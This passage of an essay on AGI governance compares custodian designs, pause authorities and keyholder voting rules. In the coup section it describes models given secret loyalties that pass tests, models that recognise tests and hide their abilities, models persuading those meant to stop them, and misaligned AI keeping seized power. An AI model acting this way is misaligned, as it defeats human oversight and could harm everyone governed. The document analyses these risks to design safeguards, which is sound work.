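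MacAskill tentatively prefers this design to a purely American project, regulated private companies or a project under the United Nations. He thinks it would be more legitimate than an American project and easier to achieve than a UN one, and that the power to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. But the project would first fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get well ahead of everyone else. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. Anyone who wants general restraint would be taking a large risk by supporting the project, because its members might not agree to pause later.

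The project would also lack an important lever. Taiwan makes almost all leading AI chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding members to make it easier for China to join later.

His model is Intelsat, the organisation that several governments set up to build the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* takes it as proof that governments can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. It also describes how Intelsat lost its monopoly, facing competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, before becoming a private company in 2001. Satellite customers mostly benefited, but if an AGI project lost its monopoly in the same way, the race would start again.

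### How a custodian could seize power

A custodian with advanced AI could use it to take over the government, as Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden explain in *AI-enabled coups*. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse or raise the alarm. If AI systems could do those jobs, a would-be dictator would no longer need to win people over.

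The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI project could give its models a secret loyalty to himself, so that they passed every test but took his side once the army and the ministries relied on them. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until nobody could resist them.

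All three would be easier with one project than with several. As Hadshar and Davidson argue, no rival would have AI of similar strength, and the project would have no commercial need to share its best systems. Fewer outside experts could find a hidden loyalty. The project would probably also be closer to the government, so neither would be much of a check on the other.

*AI Integrity* (2026) ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest kinds of tampering to carry out, much harder than degrading a model's performance. But a project's leaders would have better access than any outside attacker, and the paper warns that company executives could face unprecedented temptation during a sudden jump in AI's abilities. It also notes that American computer-crime law may not cover employees who misuse access they are allowed to have. These dangers already exist at private companies. A market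 with five developers has more executives who might attempt a coup than a single project, but each of them would face four rival developers with powerful AI.

A coup could also end with AI in charge. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the coup's leader would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him and could not easily use people to control them at the same time. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves.

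For a while, a dictator would still need people to run power stations, repair servers and make chips. They could restrain him by refusing, as soldiers can today, though he could use AI to watch them and concentrate on coercing the workers he needed most. Once AI could sustain itself without people, their refusal would no longer restrain him. Truman, by contrast, depended on assembly teams, aircrews and British airfields throughout his monopoly of the bomb.

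A project could become too powerful without anyone planning a coup. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government, if AI improves itself fast enough. This scenario is speculative, but it would make the choice of custodian very hard to reverse.

### Mistakes, deception and second opinions

Even an honest custodian could make the wrong decision, and nobody else would have the power to correct it. A custodian who waited for proof of danger might wait too long, since some AI models can recognize tests and may hide what they can do. A capable model could also try to persuade the people responsible for stopping it.

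Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a precaution against that. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run stopped immediately by asking a designated colleague. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever was on duty would have no contact with the model. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say. She compares this to the cord that any worker can pull to stop a Toyota production line.

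The president could also order a halt, but only through the person on duty, because the data centre would have no outside connection. That person would be a single point of failure, so the project would need at least two people on duty. Isolating them would also be of limited use if the president and the board relied on the model for advice about whether to stop it.

With many lever holders, there are several chances for someone to notice a danger and act. In the earlier supply-chain example, four independent holders who were each 30% likely to refuse had a 76% chance of stopping one chain, while a single custodian who was equally likely to refuse would have only a 30% chance. But if a misleading report convinced all four holders half the time that there was no danger, their chance of stopping the chain would fall to 38%.

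Redundancy helps most in an emergency at a supplier that several developers share, such as a cloud company. If four people there could each cut off a dangerous system, any one of them could stop every copy on the company's computers, though copies elsewhere would keep running.

Dispersed control is much less effective for general restraint, because every rival chain has to stop. With four chains, the sixteen independent holders in the example stopped all of them 33% of the time, hardly better than the custodian's 30%. With ten chains they would succeed only 6% of the time, while the custodian's chance would stay at 30%. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which generally favours spreading power over AI, accepts that too much dispersal can lead to a race to the bottom.

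### Designs between one and many

The risk of a coup comes mainly from a custodian's control over advanced AI. Stopping AI development requires only the power to withhold what it needs, so it may be possible to centralise that power without centralising the AI itself. The table compares two designs that try to do this and two that would keep a central project but limit its power.

| Design | Who decides | What it can stop | How someone could abuse it |
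|---|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers with agreed triggers | Inspectors judge compliance, and supplier countries withhold chips | The growth of any developer or state that breaks the rules | Supplier countries could use the rules to shut out commercial rivals |
| An authority that can only pause | A public body, subject to review by courts | Training of more capable models on its territory | Officials could punish a critic or protect big companies from newcomers |
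| A central project limited to basic training and safety tests | The project's board | The next generation of models | Its leaders could secretly keep a better model for themselves |
| A multinational project with several keys | The founding governments | Frontier training in all member countries | One member could threaten to stop a run unless it got concessions |

The supplier design relies on the small number of companies that make the essential parts. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment under international nuclear export rules has between six and 59 manufacturers. He proposes an international agency that would certify countries' AI regulation. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. A certified country's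 government could stop a company from building up a large stock of chips unless the company accepted oversight.

Fixed triggers would leave suppliers less room to hesitate or wait for someone else to refuse first. But the arrangement would be hard to use against the United States, since American companies design most of the chips. It would also leave existing data centres running, so the suppliers would have to act well before a danger became acute.

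A trigger could also start a pause directly. One of the Forethought notes suggests that the United States should stop frontier development for a month once AI crosses agreed thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties in that time. A month is very short for this, given that the atomic talks of 1946 had produced no agreement after six months.

An authority that can only pause would have no AI of its own to use to seize power. Hadshar and Davidson mention a version in which several companies compete, but each needs a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. This would go further than Rasser's proposed review agency, which would check finished models before release. The central body could restrain every company within one country by withholding approval from all of them.

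A single custodian's power would depend on what happened if it did nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework in which a government centre must test models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if the centre misses its deadline. An understaffed centre would then hardly restrain anyone. If developers had to wait for approval, understaffing would slow them down, but officials could use the delay to extract favours. One safeguard would be to let the custodian order short pauses that only a court or legislature could extend.

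Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a central project that does only the basic training and safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would give outsiders strong AI of their own and a chance to find hidden loyalties. The plan would work only if outsiders could check that the project was not hiding a much better model.

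Shared control can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, depending on how many keyholders it takes to stop a project. Suppose three keyholders judge a project independently, and each is right 80% of the time, whether the project is dangerous or safe.

| Rule for stopping | Chance that a dangerous project stops | Chance that a safe project stops by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian decides | 80% | 20% |
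| Any one of three can stop it | 99% | 49% |
| Two of three must agree | 90% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 51% | 1% |

Requiring two of three keyholders to agree before stopping a project catches more dangers and causes fewer false alarms than relying on a single custodian. Requiring all three is dangerous, because one mistaken or bribed keyholder could keep a project going. Letting any one of them stop it catches nearly every danger but causes many false alarms, which become more likely as the number of keys grows. If each of the nine founding governments in MacAskill's project could use the kill switches alone and judged no better than these keyholders, they would stop a safe project by mistake 87% of the time.

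A mistaken pause of a few days does far less harm than a mistaken pause of a year. A sensible rule would therefore let any one keyholder order a short pause but require two of three to extend it. The keyholders would also need separate sources of information. If all three took their advice from the same AI model and always made the same mistakes, they would do no better than a single custodian.
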